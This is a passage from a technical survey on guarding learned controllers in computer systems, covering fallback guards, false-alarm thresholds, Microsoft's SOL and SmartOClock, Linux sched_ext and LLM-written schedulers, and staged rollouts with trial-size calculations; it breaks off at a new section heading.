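Novelty detection assumes that a model fails on new inputs and works on familiar ones. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, tested this assumption on image classifiers, whose answers are clearly right or wrong. They used the known labels to simulate a perfect novelty detector. When the new images showed objects from categories unknown to the classifier, the detector still missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in at least half of the tests, because those errors were on familiar images.

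With blurred or brightened images, the detector missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers. One level of brightening reduced a classifier's accuracy from 94% to 80%, so a detector that rejects every image brightened that much discards four correct answers for each wrong one.

Learned controllers can also cope with some unfamiliar conditions. *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* (2026) describes a controller, trained on randomly varying demand, that decides how many copies of a service to run. It never violated its service-level objective on three new workloads, which had constant, periodic and steadily rising demand. On two others, with bursts and sudden surges, violations rose to 13.7 and 19.1. A detector that flagged all five workloads as unfamiliar would have turned the model off on three that it handled without violations.

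Detectors also miss some kinds of change. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that leading methods fail when disturbances are correlated over time, as many real ones are. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) compared eight detectors on nine kinds of fault in a simulated spacecraft landing. Corrupted observations and sudden changes of regime were easy to detect. For changes in how the spacecraft responded to its controls, the most accurate detector was slow to warn.

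Engineers can build better detectors if they know which inputs matter. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems*, Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2022) built on the load balancer of Mao and colleagues and tested their approach in simulation with recorded traffic from a large web company. They trained a separate policy for each type of workload and used a detector to choose between them. A general-purpose change detector failed both when the traffic changed smoothly and when it changed abruptly and often. A simple classifier that used only the arrival rate and size of jobs was good enough, and even a 10% error rate did not hurt performance. Rotman and colleagues' novelty detector was similarly narrow, using only download speeds.

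### Taking over when results are bad

A guard that monitors results can act without predicting whether an unfamiliar input will cause trouble. In the load balancer of Mao and colleagues, a fallback takes over from a model that is still learning when a queue exceeds 100 requests. The model chose a server for each request and decided how long to wait before sending a second copy to another server. Extra copies shorten delays when servers are lightly loaded but can overwhelm busy ones. Without the guard, the model's early choices made queues grow without limit within the first 1% of the experiment.

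The researchers trained the model to minimise this total:

Σ Δtᵢ × Mᵢ + 500 × Σ Δtᵢ × Fᵢ

Here Δtᵢ is the time since the previous decision, Mᵢ is the number of unfinished requests, and Fᵢ is 1 while the fallback is in control and 0 otherwise. A second under the fallback is therefore penalized as much as a second with 500 unfinished requests. The training algorithm can learn only from the policy's own actions, so it ignores the periods when the fallback is in control. Repeated takeovers after a long period without any usually mean that the workload has changed, so they trigger more random choices for a while, which helps the learner find a new policy. Once the learner had adapted, response times were 9.8% lower than with the best fixed rule on one workload and 11.5% lower on another.

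Mao and colleagues prove that ruling out unsafe states does not change the best policy, provided that this policy never enters them. If the best policy would occasionally let a queue exceed 100, the learner has to settle for a worse one. Their claim that the learner never does worse than the fallback is too strong, because the fallback takes over only after the learner has built up a long queue.

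A sudden takeover also hides information from the learner. The fallback's action replaces every unsafe proposal, so a slightly bad proposal and a terrible one have the same result. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, blend the two actions instead:

action = (1 − λ) × model's action + λ × fallback's action

The fallback's weight, λ, rises from 0 to 1 as the risk grows. For example, if the model proposes 200 megabits per second, the fallback proposes 100 and λ is 0.25, the sender transmits at 175. The learner's random exploration also shrinks to 75% of its usual size. Cao and colleagues tested the method in simulations and on a real cart that balances a pole. The method requires every action between the two proposals to be valid, so it suits a sending rate but not a choice between two query plans.

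A guard can also correct individual decisions while continuing to use the model, as the rules of Hè and colleagues do. *SafeLink-Agent* (2026) applied this approach to video over Starlink satellite connections, using a rule that accounted for conditions such as little buffered video or a risky link. On difficult connections, the share of sessions with severe pauses fell from 44% to 10% for Pensieve, and from 38% to 11% and 34% to 8% for two other learned controllers.

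Some results, such as the effect of a new database index, arrive too late to be much use. A monitor can supplement them with predictions from a second model. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) found that accurate predictions led to faster detection. Inaccurate predictions could make the monitor worse than one without them, unless it adjusted the weight it gave them.

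### Thresholds and false alarms

Suppose a monitor checks a healthy system once a second and wrongly reports a failure 0.1% of the time. With 86,400 checks a day, it causes about 86 needless switches a day if each false alarm triggers one. If the guard instead waits for three reported failures in a row, and the errors are independent, the chance of a false alarm at any given second is 0.001³, or one in a billion, which is about one needless switch every 32 years. Waiting delays the response to a real failure by two seconds.

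But errors are rarely independent. Consecutive checks often use overlapping data. In Rotman and colleagues' novelty detector, each sample shares 13 of its 14 downloads with the next, so one odd download can affect many samples. Real workloads also change gradually, and a faulty sensor may give wrong readings for minutes.

Suppose the monitor still raises a false alarm on 0.1% of checks, but each one has a 90% chance of being followed by another at the next check. The 86 false alarms a day then come in about nine bursts, and 81% of the bursts last at least three checks. Requiring three failures in a row still leaves about seven needless switches a day. Engineers can space the checks further apart to make them more independent, but this lengthens the delay. They need to measure false alarms on recordings of real traffic, because the error rate of a single check is a poor predictor of needless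 switches.

The delay is two seconds only if the monitor recognises a real failure at every check. If each check has an independent 50% chance of recognising the failure, the guard needs 14 checks on average to get three detections in a row, compared with 2 to get one.

Averaging involves a similar trade-off. Suppose the delay on a path jumps from 40 to 100 milliseconds and the guard's limit is 60. An average over 10 seconds exceeds the limit after 4 seconds, while an average over 60 seconds takes 21. A 15-second disturbance of the same size would therefore trip the guard with the shorter average but not with the longer one. Which is better depends on whether 15 seconds of high delay would do more harm than a needless switch.

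For queues, some theory can guide the choice of when to stop using a learned policy. *RL-QN* (2020) analyses a system that uses a learned policy while queues are below a limit and a policy known to be stable above it. Once the learner has found a good policy, the chance of exceeding the limit falls exponentially as the limit rises, while the backlog that builds up before the queues return below it grows only polynomially. A high limit therefore does little harm in that model, but in a system with retries it must stay below the length at which queues can no longer drain.

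### Returning control to the model

If a guard uses the same limit for leaving the model and returning to it, a queue that hovers around that limit can cause constant switching. Engineers therefore set the limit for returning well below the limit for leaving, a design called *hysteresis*. Hamadanian and colleagues switch to the fallback when any queue exceeds 50 requests and return to the model when every queue is below 3. Mao and colleagues keep the fallback in control until all the queues are empty.

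Separate levels do not help if the model is still unsuited to the conditions. A short queue under the fallback does not show that the model would work too. If the model takes 20 seconds to overfill a queue and the fallback takes 10 seconds to drain it, the guard switches to the fallback 2,880 times a day. Making each fallback period twice as long as the last reduces this to 14 switches in the first day. The guard can reset the fallback period to its original length after the model has run well for long enough.

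A novelty detector can keep checking inputs while the fallback is in control, so it may show when familiar conditions have returned. But some inputs depend on which policy is running. For example, queue lengths may look unfamiliar under the fallback only because it keeps them shorter than the model ever did.

### Replacing the model behind the same guard

Wan and colleagues work out when engineers can replace a model without repeating the safety argument for the whole system. They call an action *viable* if it keeps the system within its safety condition and leaves the fallback able to take over. Three conditions are together sufficient:

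- At each step, the guard computes a set of permitted actions, with a known limit on the chance that any action in the set is not viable.
- The model can act only through the guard, which runs the fallback if the model's proposal is outside the set.
- Engineers have shown in advance that viable actions and the fallback keep the system safe, apart from a small remaining risk.

The chance of ever violating the safety condition is then at most:

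Γ + Σεₜ + η

Γ is the chance that the guard's estimate of the system's state is wrong at any time, εₜ is the chance of an error in computing the permitted set at step t, and η is the remaining risk in the engineers' advance argument. None of these depends on the model, so the bound holds even if someone replaces the model with a hostile one while the system is running, and a bad model only makes the fallback run more often.

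For example, suppose a server's queue must not exceed 100 requests. The guard estimates that the queue holds between 60 and 75, so it lets a learned load balancer send any batch of up to 25. Suppose also that the chance that at least one estimate that day is wrong is at most 0.1%, the calculation is exact, and the remaining risk is 0.05%. The total risk for the day is then at most 0.15%, whichever model the load balancer uses.

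The guarantee fails if the guard instead tests each proposal separately and the model can retry. Suppose the queue holds 80 requests, the model keeps proposing a batch of 30, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting it. If the guard takes a new, noisy reading for each test, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance in ten attempts is 40%, as in the earlier calculation. If it uses the same reading for all ten, the chance stays at 5%. Independent errors reduce false alarms when the guard requires three alarms in a row, but they make a wrong acceptance more likely when the model can retry.

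The estimate also has to hold for the whole period. If it has a 0.1% chance of being wrong each second, it will be wrong about 86 times a day on average, and the bound is useless. The chance of an error grows with the number of estimates too. If a guard uses 13 independent estimates that are each right 95% of the time, they are all right only 51% of the time. A guard that skips its check whenever the model reports high confidence loses the guarantee.

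Several of the detectors described above are specific to one model. Rotman and colleagues' value networks predict the rewards of one Pensieve policy, and Guérin and colleagues note that a different network makes different mistakes and so needs a different monitor. Engineers who replace the model have to rebuild or recheck such detectors. They can keep a limit on queue length, because it does not refer to the model, but they still have to show that no new model could put the system in a state it cannot recover from before the fallback takes over.

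Wan and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every guard. Suppose two states look alike, and an action is viable in one but not in the other. If α is the chance that the guard's permitted set is unsafe in the dangerous state, β is the chance that it blocks the action in the harmless state, and δ measures how well its readings can distinguish the two, then:

α + β + δ ≥ 1

For instance, a sender may be unable to tell whether a long round trip comes from a full queue or from Wi-Fi equipment that holds back acknowledgements. If the readings are identical in both cases, δ is 0. A guard that permits a faster rate in at most 5% of full-queue cases must then block it in at least 95% of the harmless Wi-Fi cases. If better measurements raise δ to 0.3, the guard must still block at least 65% of them. Without better measurements, the guard can either switch to the fallback or permit only actions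 that are acceptable in both cases, such as slowing down slightly.

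## Building the guard into servers and operating system kernels

A guard's checks need processor time, usually on the same machine as the model. If that machine is overloaded, the guard may have to wait while the model is doing harm. Some guards run as ordinary programs alongside customers' work. Others run inside the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware and when each program runs.

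### SOL's two loops

Microsoft's SOL is a framework for writing learned management programs that run on cloud servers. Wang and colleagues counted 77 management programs on Azure's servers and concluded that 35% of them could benefit from learning on the server itself. Sending the data off the server is often impractical. For example, scanning the memory of one 16-gigabyte virtual machine every 300 milliseconds produces 100 megabytes of data a minute. But management programs have a lower priority than customers' work, and some are limited to 1% of the processor, so the server can delay them at any time.

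SOL therefore divides each program into two loops. The model loop collects measurements, updates the model and puts predictions in a queue. The control loop takes predictions from the queue and acts on them, for instance by changing the processor's speed. It needs little processor time, and if no prediction arrives within a set time, it takes a safe action.

Developers also have to write several safeguards. One function checks every measurement before the model can learn from it, and another periodically tests the model's accuracy. While the model is failing this test, it keeps learning, but SOL withholds its predictions and sends the control loop a default from a simple rule. Predictions and defaults both have expiry times, because even a simple rule may rely on old data.

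A further check measures the effect on customers or the server, however well the model appears to be doing. If the effect is bad, SOL pauses the control loop and runs a corrective function. Each program also has a clean-up function that stops it and restores the normal settings. Operators can call this function at any time, even if the program has crashed, without knowing how the program works.

Wang and colleagues built three programs this way. SmartOverclock runs the processor faster than normal when that helps a customer's work. SmartHarvest lends out idle cores. SmartMemory moves less-used data from fast memory to a slower, cheaper kind.

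| | SmartOverclock | SmartHarvest | SmartMemory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between predictions | 1 second | 25 milliseconds | 38 seconds |
| Data it discards | Impossible counter readings | Readings taken while customers used every available core | Failed memory scans |
| Sign of a bad model | Overclocking brings less reward than normal speed would | Customers often run out of idle cores | The model misses over 25% of memory accesses in a sample |
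| Sign of harm | The processor does little useful work | Customers' programs wait too long for a core | Over 20% of accesses go to slow memory |
| Correction | Return to normal speed | Return all cores | Move the busiest data back |

SmartHarvest discards some accurate readings. Suppose a customer has 8 cores, SmartHarvest has lent out 3, and the customer is using the other 5. The reading is the same whether the customer needs exactly 5 cores or wants 7. A model trained on such readings would underestimate demand.

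### Breaking the models on purpose

The researchers then introduced faults and compared the results with and without the relevant safeguards.

| Fault | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| SmartOverclock: 5% of readings are invalid | Performance falls 17% | No loss |
| SmartOverclock: the model always picks the highest speed | Power use rises 268% | Rises 18% |
| SmartOverclock: the model stalls for 30 seconds as work stops | Power use rises 36% | Rises 3% |
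| SmartHarvest: the model learns from the misleading readings | 99th-percentile latency rises by up to 40% | Rises by much less than 10% |
| SmartHarvest: the model stalls for 1 second as demand rises | 99th-percentile latency rises by up to 30% | The rise is up to three times smaller |
| SmartMemory: the workload keeps starting and stopping | Meets its target 66% of the time | 90% of the time |

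The 268% figure comes from a workload that mostly waits for the disk, so a faster processor only wastes power. The same broken model did no harm to a busy data store that always benefits from more speed. The damage therefore depends on what the customer is running, which the cloud provider cannot see.

The SmartMemory test shows why SOL checks both the model and its effects. The check on effects quickly corrected brief violations. But about 800 seconds into the test, the model became inaccurate for several rounds in a row, and the check on effects alone took minutes to repair the damage. With the accuracy check also on, SOL stopped using the predictions in time to avoid the violation.

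The researchers ran these experiments on a single server and chose both the faults and the safeguards. "Overclocking" meant choosing speeds between 1.5 and 2.3 gigahertz on a processor that can run at 2.6, so the tests put no unusual strain on the hardware. The 30-second stall affected only the model loop. Both loops run in the same process, so if the server paused the whole process, the control loop would stop too. An overclocked processor would then probably stay overclocked until the process resumed or an operator called the clean-up function.

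### From one server to a rack

Real overclocking also wears out the processor and uses power that the server shares with others in its rack. In *SmartOClock*, Stojkovic, Misra and colleagues (2024) describe a later Microsoft system that limits both. They estimate that overclocking a processor half the time would age it by five years in less than a year. Each server is therefore allowed to overclock for only a set share of the time, such as 10%, and refuses further requests once it has used that up.

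A central program also gives each server a power budget. In the paper's example, a rack can supply 1,300 watts and its two servers normally use 400 and 300, which leaves 600. Overclocking usually takes an extra 50 watts on the first server and 100 on the second. The program divides the spare 600 watts in the same proportion, giving 200 to the first server and 400 to the second, so their budgets are 600 and 700 watts.

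Because these budgets are based on forecasts, a server that reaches its budget may try a higher one, for example by adding 20 watts. If the rack sends no warning within 30 seconds, the server can add another 20. The rack warns all its servers when their total power use nears the rack's limit, for example at 95%. Any server testing a higher budget then lowers it by one step and waits longer before trying again. If the rack has to force its servers to slow down, those testing higher budgets return to their original ones.

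When a service cannot overclock, it starts more virtual machines instead, which can take minutes. Servers therefore predict when they will run out of power or overclocking time and warn the service in advance.

SmartOClock also measures the benefit of overclocking differently from SmartOverclock, which counted overclocking as helpful if the processor completed more instructions per second. Stojkovic and colleagues found that such indirect measures can mislead, since some services missed their latency targets even at low processor use while others met them at high use. SmartOClock therefore lets each service specify the measurement that triggers overclocking, such as its latency.

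In a test on 36 servers, SmartOClock cut 99th-percentile latency by 9% and cost by 30% compared with a leading method that only adds virtual machines. In simulations based on production data, it reduced forced slowdowns by up to 95% compared with other practical policies. Microsoft built a two-rack cluster for experiments with production workloads, but this is still far from a rollout across Azure. To set up the cluster, engineers had to bypass software checks that normally remove servers with unexpected configurations.

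### Guardrails inside the kernel

SOL's checks belong to individual programs. Saxena and colleagues object that this makes it hard to state a rule for the whole system, such as a limit on memory delays that several learned components affect together. It also leaves developers to write every check themselves. In their own framework, developers write short rules instead, and a compiler produces the monitors. The rules can cover six kinds of property:

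- The model's inputs resemble its training data.
- Similar inputs lead to similar outputs.
- Outputs stay within legal limits.
- Decisions are good enough. A learned cache, for example, must do better than one that discards items at random.
- The model saves more time than it takes to run.
- The system stays fair, and every task keeps making progress.

If a property fails, the kernel can log the failure, replace the model with a fallback, retrain the model, or lower the priority of some tasks or stop them. Retraining is risky because a malicious program could trigger it constantly. Stopping tasks is drastic, so Saxena and colleagues recommend it mainly when no fallback can take over.

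A check can run on a timer or whenever the kernel calls a particular function. The timer suits very fast models such as LinnOS. When LinnOS predicts a slow response from a storage drive, the system sends the request to another drive that holds a copy of the data. If LinnOS wrongly predicts a fast response, the request goes to a slow drive. An example rule checks the rate of these errors once a second and turns the model off if the rate is above 5%. In a test, average response times fell after the rule took effect.

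A timer adds almost no time to each request, but thousands of requests may go through before the next check. The rule also has no way to turn the model back on. Waiting for the error rate to fall would not work, because a model that is off cannot send requests to the wrong drive. An operator could let the model keep making predictions without acting on them, and compare them with the actual response times.

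Saxena and colleagues warn that guardrails can trigger one another. Suppose one rule lowers the priority of background tasks when a database becomes slow, and another restores their priority when any of them has waited 100 milliseconds. On an overloaded server, each correction would violate the other rule, and the system would switch back and forth between the two priorities. Engineers could give one rule precedence, but they would first have to notice the conflict.

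The paper proposes a design and tests only this one example, without measuring how much processor time the monitors use. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) presents BPFence, a related design that compiles written security rules into kernel monitors. Its rule language is more precise about what a monitor can do, because it distinguishes points in the kernel where a monitor can block an action from those where it can only observe one. Guards for learned components need the same distinction, because a monitor that detects an illegal output only after the kernel has acted on it cannot prevent the harm.

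### A replaceable scheduler in Linux

Linux already has a working guard for one kernel policy, the scheduler. Since version 6.12, a feature called sched_ext has let administrators load a custom scheduler while the system is running. The custom scheduler is an eBPF program, a small program that runs inside the kernel. Before the kernel loads the program, a *verifier* rejects it if it could misuse memory or run forever.

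The verifier cannot determine whether a scheduler works well, so the kernel also checks it at run time. If the scheduler chooses a core that a task is not allowed to use, the kernel ignores the choice. If an internal error occurs or a task stalls, the kernel switches back to the default scheduler. According to the Linux kernel documentation, an administrator can force the same switch with a key combination. During the switch, the kernel runs every task in turns of 5 milliseconds and balances the load between cores every half second.

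The watchdog for stalled tasks, even with its limit set to the maximum of 30 seconds, would probably miss the policy that raised a PostgreSQL database's latency to 4.4 seconds in Sysman and colleagues' tests. An operator who cares about latency needs to monitor it separately.

The watchdog can also stall, so the kernel's regular timer checks that it is still running. The Linux *sched_ext* patch that introduced the watchdog includes two sample error messages. In one, the kernel removed a scheduler because a task had waited 6.5 seconds. In the other, it removed a scheduler because the watchdog had not run for 5 seconds.

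According to the documentation, the system will keep its integrity whatever the loaded scheduler does, but Heo, in a later *sched_ext* patch, describes how a bad scheduler could freeze a large machine. If it puts many tasks in one queue, and each task may run only on certain cores, all the cores compete for access to the queue while they search for tasks they are allowed to run, and some may stop responding. Unresponsive cores can be the first sign of trouble, and the only remedy used to be crashing the machine. The patch makes the kernel's detector for frozen cores remove the loaded scheduler first.

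Meta has encountered a milder form of this problem. Dai and Newton (2025), in *LAVD*, describe a machine on which more than 50 cores shared a queue and performed poorly because they competed for access to it. LAVD is a scheduler for the Steam Deck, a handheld games console, and Meta wants to make it the default for services that don't have a specialised scheduler. The company was deploying it on some of its production servers, according to TechRadar's *That's a crossover we never saw coming*.

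Meta also uses sched_ext for specialised work. Lu and Andrei, of Meta, report that the company deployed a custom scheduler on tens of thousands of graphics processors and raised their utilisation by 9% for some types of model. Meta (2026) built a scheduler that divides its advertising servers' cores between urgent and less urgent work. The company reports 28% lower 99th-percentile latency in the stage that retrieves ads, though the servers moved to a newer kernel at the same time. Two later updates changed only the scheduler and cut the service's 99th-percentile latency by a further 60%.

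Meta built the advertising scheduler because the newer kernel's default scheduler made ads slower to retrieve. If sched_ext removes the custom scheduler, the servers return to that default and keep working, but they rank fewer ads. An operator in this position has to monitor how often the fallback takes over and keep enough spare capacity to handle the load when it does.

### Schedulers written by language models

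The schedulers Meta describes are hand-designed, but sched_ext applies the same checks regardless of who or what wrote the code, so researchers have used it to try schedulers written by language models. As with Google's AlphaEvolve, the model writes the code beforehand and does not take part in individual decisions.

In *Towards Agentic OS*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) first gave a coding agent full access to a machine and asked it to write a simple scheduler that runs tasks in order of arrival. One of three attempts succeeded, taking 33 minutes and costing $6. The resulting scheduler was slower than Linux's default scheduler on some workloads. The agent had administrator rights and could have crashed the machine during its tests.

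Their framework, SchedCP, does not give the agent these rights. The agent submits its scheduler code, which must first pass the kernel's verifier. A second program then checks for faults that the verifier does not cover, such as tasks that never get to run. Next, the scheduler runs in a small, isolated virtual machine. If it passes every test, SchedCP allows a limited trial on real machines and reverses the change if performance drops.

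With this framework, the agent needed 2.5 minutes and $0.45 to produce a scheduler. The agent made one large compilation job run 1.79 times as fast as it did under the default scheduler, and more than halved 99th-percentile latency in a benchmark. Both gains came from choosing and configuring existing hand-written schedulers, and the agent's first choice for the benchmark did worse than the default. A scheduler that the agent wrote itself cut the average latency of batch jobs by 20%. The evaluation measured speed and cost but not how reliably SchedCP catches dangerous schedulers.

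Zhang and colleagues had a newer model, GPT-5.5, write schedulers for 120 combinations of machine, main workload and background work. The main measure improved over the default scheduler in all 120, by an average of 26.5%. The paper breaks down 69 attempts from a sample of these combinations. Twelve failed to compile or to pass the verifier. Of the 57 that ran, 33 missed their performance targets and 24 were good enough to accept.

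One accepted scheduler handled a Redis database that shared its cores with heavy computation. It gave Redis a limited boost whenever new work arrived for it, and held back the computation slightly only when Redis had recently been active. This cut Redis's 99th-percentile latency from 14.1 to 10.9 milliseconds, while the computation kept 89% of its former speed.

Each scheduler ran only the workload it was written for, with at most one kind of background work, so the results do not show what happens when the workload changes. Average latency rose by up to 8.7% in a few cases, even though 99th percentile latency fell. Zhang and colleagues recommend stronger analysis, longer stress tests and further guards before anyone uses such schedulers in production.

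### When the guard itself stalls

The designs differ most in what happens when the guard stops working.

| Design | What it stops | Main cost | If the guard stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOL | Bad data, inaccurate or late predictions, and harm that developers chose to measure | Developers write safeguards for every program | The last setting probably stays until the program resumes or an operator intervenes |
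| SmartOClock | Overclocking beyond a server's power or wear limits | Servers refuse some useful requests | If the central program fails, servers keep their last budgets, and the rack can still force them to slow down |
| Kernel guardrails | Violations of any rule the kernel can check | Processor time for the checks, not yet measured | The proposal does not cover this |
| sched_ext | Memory errors, endless loops and stalled tasks | Losing the custom scheduler's benefits after a switch | The kernel's timer or its detector for frozen cores removes the scheduler |

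SOL's safeguards take little extra code. The original SmartHarvest had few of them, yet it grew only from 1,900 lines to 1,990 when the researchers rebuilt it in SOL. Deciding what to measure and where to set the limits is harder than writing the code.

sched_ext copes best with a stalled guard because each layer depends on something more basic than the one above it. The watchdog needs a turn on a processor, while the timer that checks it does not have to wait for the scheduler. SOL could do something similar if the processor's speed setting expired on its own unless the program kept renewing it. Even if the whole program stopped, the processor would then return to its normal speed. Stojkovic and colleagues are already working with hardware makers to move part of SmartOClock's power control into the processor's firmware. Their aim is efficiency, but the change could also keep that control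 working when the server's software is too busy to run it.

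## Releasing a learned controller in stages

A learned controller can pass its tests, run behind a working guard and still perform badly for real users. Engineers therefore release it in stages, each to more users than the last.

| Stage | Who decides | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | The model, on recorded data | Obvious errors, at no risk | How the network would have responded to different decisions |
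| Shadow mode | The model proposes, but the old controller acts | Crashes, slow decisions, bad predictions | The effects of the model's decisions |
| Small randomized trial | The model, for a few sessions picked at random | Large effects on real users | Slight harm and rare failures |
| Canary rollout | The model, for a growing share of machines or users | Problems that appear only at scale | Harm to everyone else, unless engineers measure it |
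| Wide release | The model, almost everywhere | The total effect | Other causes of a change, if nobody still uses the old controller |

### Replaying recorded data

Much of the public evidence on these stages comes from video streaming, where playback stalls if the player's buffer runs out of downloaded segments. To replay a recorded session, engineers let the new controller choose the quality of each segment, then use the recorded download speeds to calculate how the buffer would have changed:

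b(t+1) = max(0, b(t) − s(t)/c(t)) + T

Here b(t) is the number of seconds of video in the buffer, s(t) is the size of the segment that the new controller chose, c(t) is the recorded speed, and T is the segment's length in seconds.

This assumes that the speed would have been the same for any segment size. But a sender starts slowly, so a small download may finish before the sender reaches full speed. In a hypothetical recording, the old controller downloaded a 0.25-megabyte segment in 0.4 seconds, a speed of 5 megabits per second. The new controller chooses a 2-megabyte version. Replay predicts that this will take 3.2 seconds and stall a player with 2 seconds of video left. On the real path, the larger download might have averaged 20 megabits per second and taken 0.8 seconds.

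*CausalSim* (Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues, 2022) reports this error in data from Puffer, a research website that streams live television. The researchers had adjusted a hand-written controller to reduce stalling. Ordinary replay predicted that it would stall 1.34 times as much as a simple rule, but on the live site it stalled only 0.7 times as much, so relying on the replay would have meant rejecting an improvement.

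Their own simulator corrects for the old controller's influence. Puffer assigns controllers at random, so the underlying network conditions should be similar for all of them. The simulator uses this to separate the network's effect from that of each controller's choices, then estimates the speed a different choice would have achieved. Its predictions of stalling were off by at most 28%, compared with 49–68% for ordinary replay. That is still far too imprecise to detect a change of a few percent, and the method first needs data from a live randomized trial.

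Replay is more reliable when the model's decisions barely affect the recorded data. This is the case for web caches, because people mostly request the same files whatever the cache has stored. *Cold-RL* (2025) uses a learned policy to decide which files a cache should discard, and falls back to a conventional rule if the model takes too long. On replayed requests, a very small cache answered 35% of them with the learned policy, compared with 14% with the best conventional one. With a large cache, both policies answered 92%. In three months of production use, the learned policy cut traffic to the original servers by 23% without a crash.

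### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the model receives live data and engineers record what it would have done, but the old controller still makes the decisions. The records show whether the model crashes or responds too slowly under real load, and how often the guard would have overruled it. Engineers can also check some of the model's predictions. For example, if it predicts how long each version of a video segment will take to download, they can check only the prediction for the version that the old controller requested.

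In shadow mode, the model's decisions are harder to judge because they have no effect. Suppose the old controller keeps the congestion window at about 100 packets and the model always proposes 10% more than the current window. The proposals stay at about 110, which looks harmless. If the model controlled the window, each increase would build on the last, and after ten decisions the window would be about 259 packets. A good model can also look erratic in shadow mode if the old controller lets queues grow to lengths absent from the model's training data.

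### The Puffer trial

Engineers can learn the effects of a model's decisions only by letting it make some. Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2020), in *Learning in situ*, did this on the streaming service Puffer. They randomly assigned each viewing session to one of five controllers, without telling viewers which one they had. The main trial lasted about eight months and covered 637,189 streams, totaling 13.1 years of viewing.

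| Controller | How it chooses quality | Time stalled | Picture quality (decibels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer-Based | A simple rule based on how much video is in the buffer | 0.19% | 16.56 |
| MPC-HM | Plans ahead using an average of the last five download speeds | 0.22% | 16.61 |
| RobustMPC-HM | Plans ahead with a more cautious forecast | 0.12% | 16.01 |
| Pensieve | A neural network trained in simulation | 0.17% | 16.26 |
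| Fugu | Plans ahead using a learned forecast trained on Puffer's own data | 0.13% | 16.64 |

In the researchers' laboratory tests, which replayed recorded network speeds, Pensieve stalled less than any other algorithm. On the live site, its picture quality was worse than the Buffer-Based rule's, and it stalled slightly less, but that difference was within the margin of error.

Yan and colleagues suggest several reasons. The recordings used to train Pensieve had a different range of speeds from Puffer's real connections. Its designers had tested it mainly on a single video. Pensieve also aimed for a high bitrate (the amount of data per second of video), whereas the other controllers aimed directly for picture quality and had more information about it.

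The researchers retrained Pensieve on speeds recorded on Puffer itself and ran another trial for a month. The new version did better than the original but still significantly worse than the Buffer-Based rule. One possible reason is that training on recorded speeds assumes a segment's size does not affect its download speed, the same error that Alomar and colleagues found.

Fugu had the best picture quality and stalled less than every controller except RobustMPC-HM. Its model only predicts how long each segment will take to download, and a conventional algorithm makes the decision. The prediction can be checked within seconds, so Fugu could learn from ordinary viewing data without a simulator. A version of Fugu trained on the laboratory network did far worse on the live site than any other controller, so the design alone does not explain its success. But versions retrained daily did not perform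 measurably better than versions that were months old.

One server at Stanford University streamed all of this video, so a company with servers close to its users might get different results. Still, the trial shows that doing well in simulation is weak evidence that a controller will do well with real users.

### Facebook's readable policy

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning*, describe a larger trial at Facebook. They trained a neural network in a simulator on more than 100,000 recorded sessions. Its decisions turned out to follow a nearly straight-line pattern, so they replaced it with a formula that engineers could read and check:

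target bitrate = a × predicted speed + b × buffered video + c

The player then picks the highest available bitrate below the target. In simulation, video stalled only 0.8% more with the formula than with the neural network on average, but 8.9% more at the 95th percentile. Training such a formula without the neural network gave worse results than Facebook's existing controller.

In a week-long trial with over 30 million sessions, the formula raised the average bitrate by 1.6% and reduced stalls by 0.4%. The rise in bitrate was statistically significant on every day of the trial, but the reduction in stalls was not, as Yan and colleagues point out. On connections slower than 500 kilobits per second, the bitrate rose by 5.9% and stalls fell by 2.4%.

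These gains are much smaller than the 12–25% that Pensieve's designers reported. Mao, Chen and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to the good connections of Facebook's web users. They also concede that for a simple formula with fixed inputs, searching directly for good values of a, b and c is currently more practical than reinforcement learning.

### How many sessions a trial needs

A standard rule of thumb gives the number of sessions that each group in a trial needs:

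n = 16 × (σ/Δ)²

σ is the standard deviation of the measurement, and Δ is the smallest difference engineers want to detect. With this many sessions, a trial has about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The 16 comes from requiring the difference to be 2.8 times its standard error, σ × √(2/n).

Internet measurements vary a lot. On Puffer, only 4% of streams stalled, so a few bad sessions strongly affect the average. The table assumes a standard deviation of twice the mean. It also shows how long a canary would take to collect the data if it received 1% of the sessions on a hypothetical service with a million sessions a day.

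| Change to detect | Sessions per group | Time for the canary |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 256 | 37 minutes |
| 10% | 6,400 | 15 hours |
| 5% | 25,600 | 2.6 days |
| 1% | 640,000 | 64 days |

A small canary can therefore reveal a disaster within an hour, but slight harm may take months to detect. Comparing the canary with all the remaining sessions, instead of a control group of equal size, roughly halves these times. Yan and colleagues calculate that distinguishing two controllers that differ by 15% on Puffer takes about two years of viewing. By the same square rule, a 1% difference would take about 450 years of viewing. Puffer streams to about 60 viewers at a time, so collecting this much would take more than seven years.

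A canary can also miss a rare disaster. If a fault breaks one session in 100,000, it has a 90% chance of not appearing in a canary with 10,000 sessions. For a 95% chance that the fault appears at least once, the canary needs about 300,000 sessions.

The formula assumes that sessions are independent, but sessions on the same server share its hardware faults and its network. Suppose each server handles 10,000 sessions and the correlation between any two of them is only 0.001. The trial then needs 11 times as many sessions, about 7 million per group instead of 640,000. Engineers can check for existing differences between the groups by first running the old controller in both, called an A/A test. In a trial covering 30 million daily users, *Towards User-level QoE* (2025) did this for five days before testing a system that adjusts a video controller to each user. The two groups differed by up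 to 0.06% before the change and by 0.08% to 0.28% afterwards, so the smallest daily gain was barely larger than the largest difference before the change.

With enough data, even trivial differences can be statistically significant. *Human-in-the-Loop Bandwidth Estimation for Quality of Experience Optimization in Real-Time Video Communication* (2025) reports Microsoft's test of a learned bandwidth estimator on more than 25 million Teams calls. The video quality score rose by 0.05%, which was almost certainly not due to chance, but users would hardly notice it. The 11% fall in the share of calls that users rated as poor matters much more, although it covers only the calls that people chose to rate.

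### When the two groups share a link

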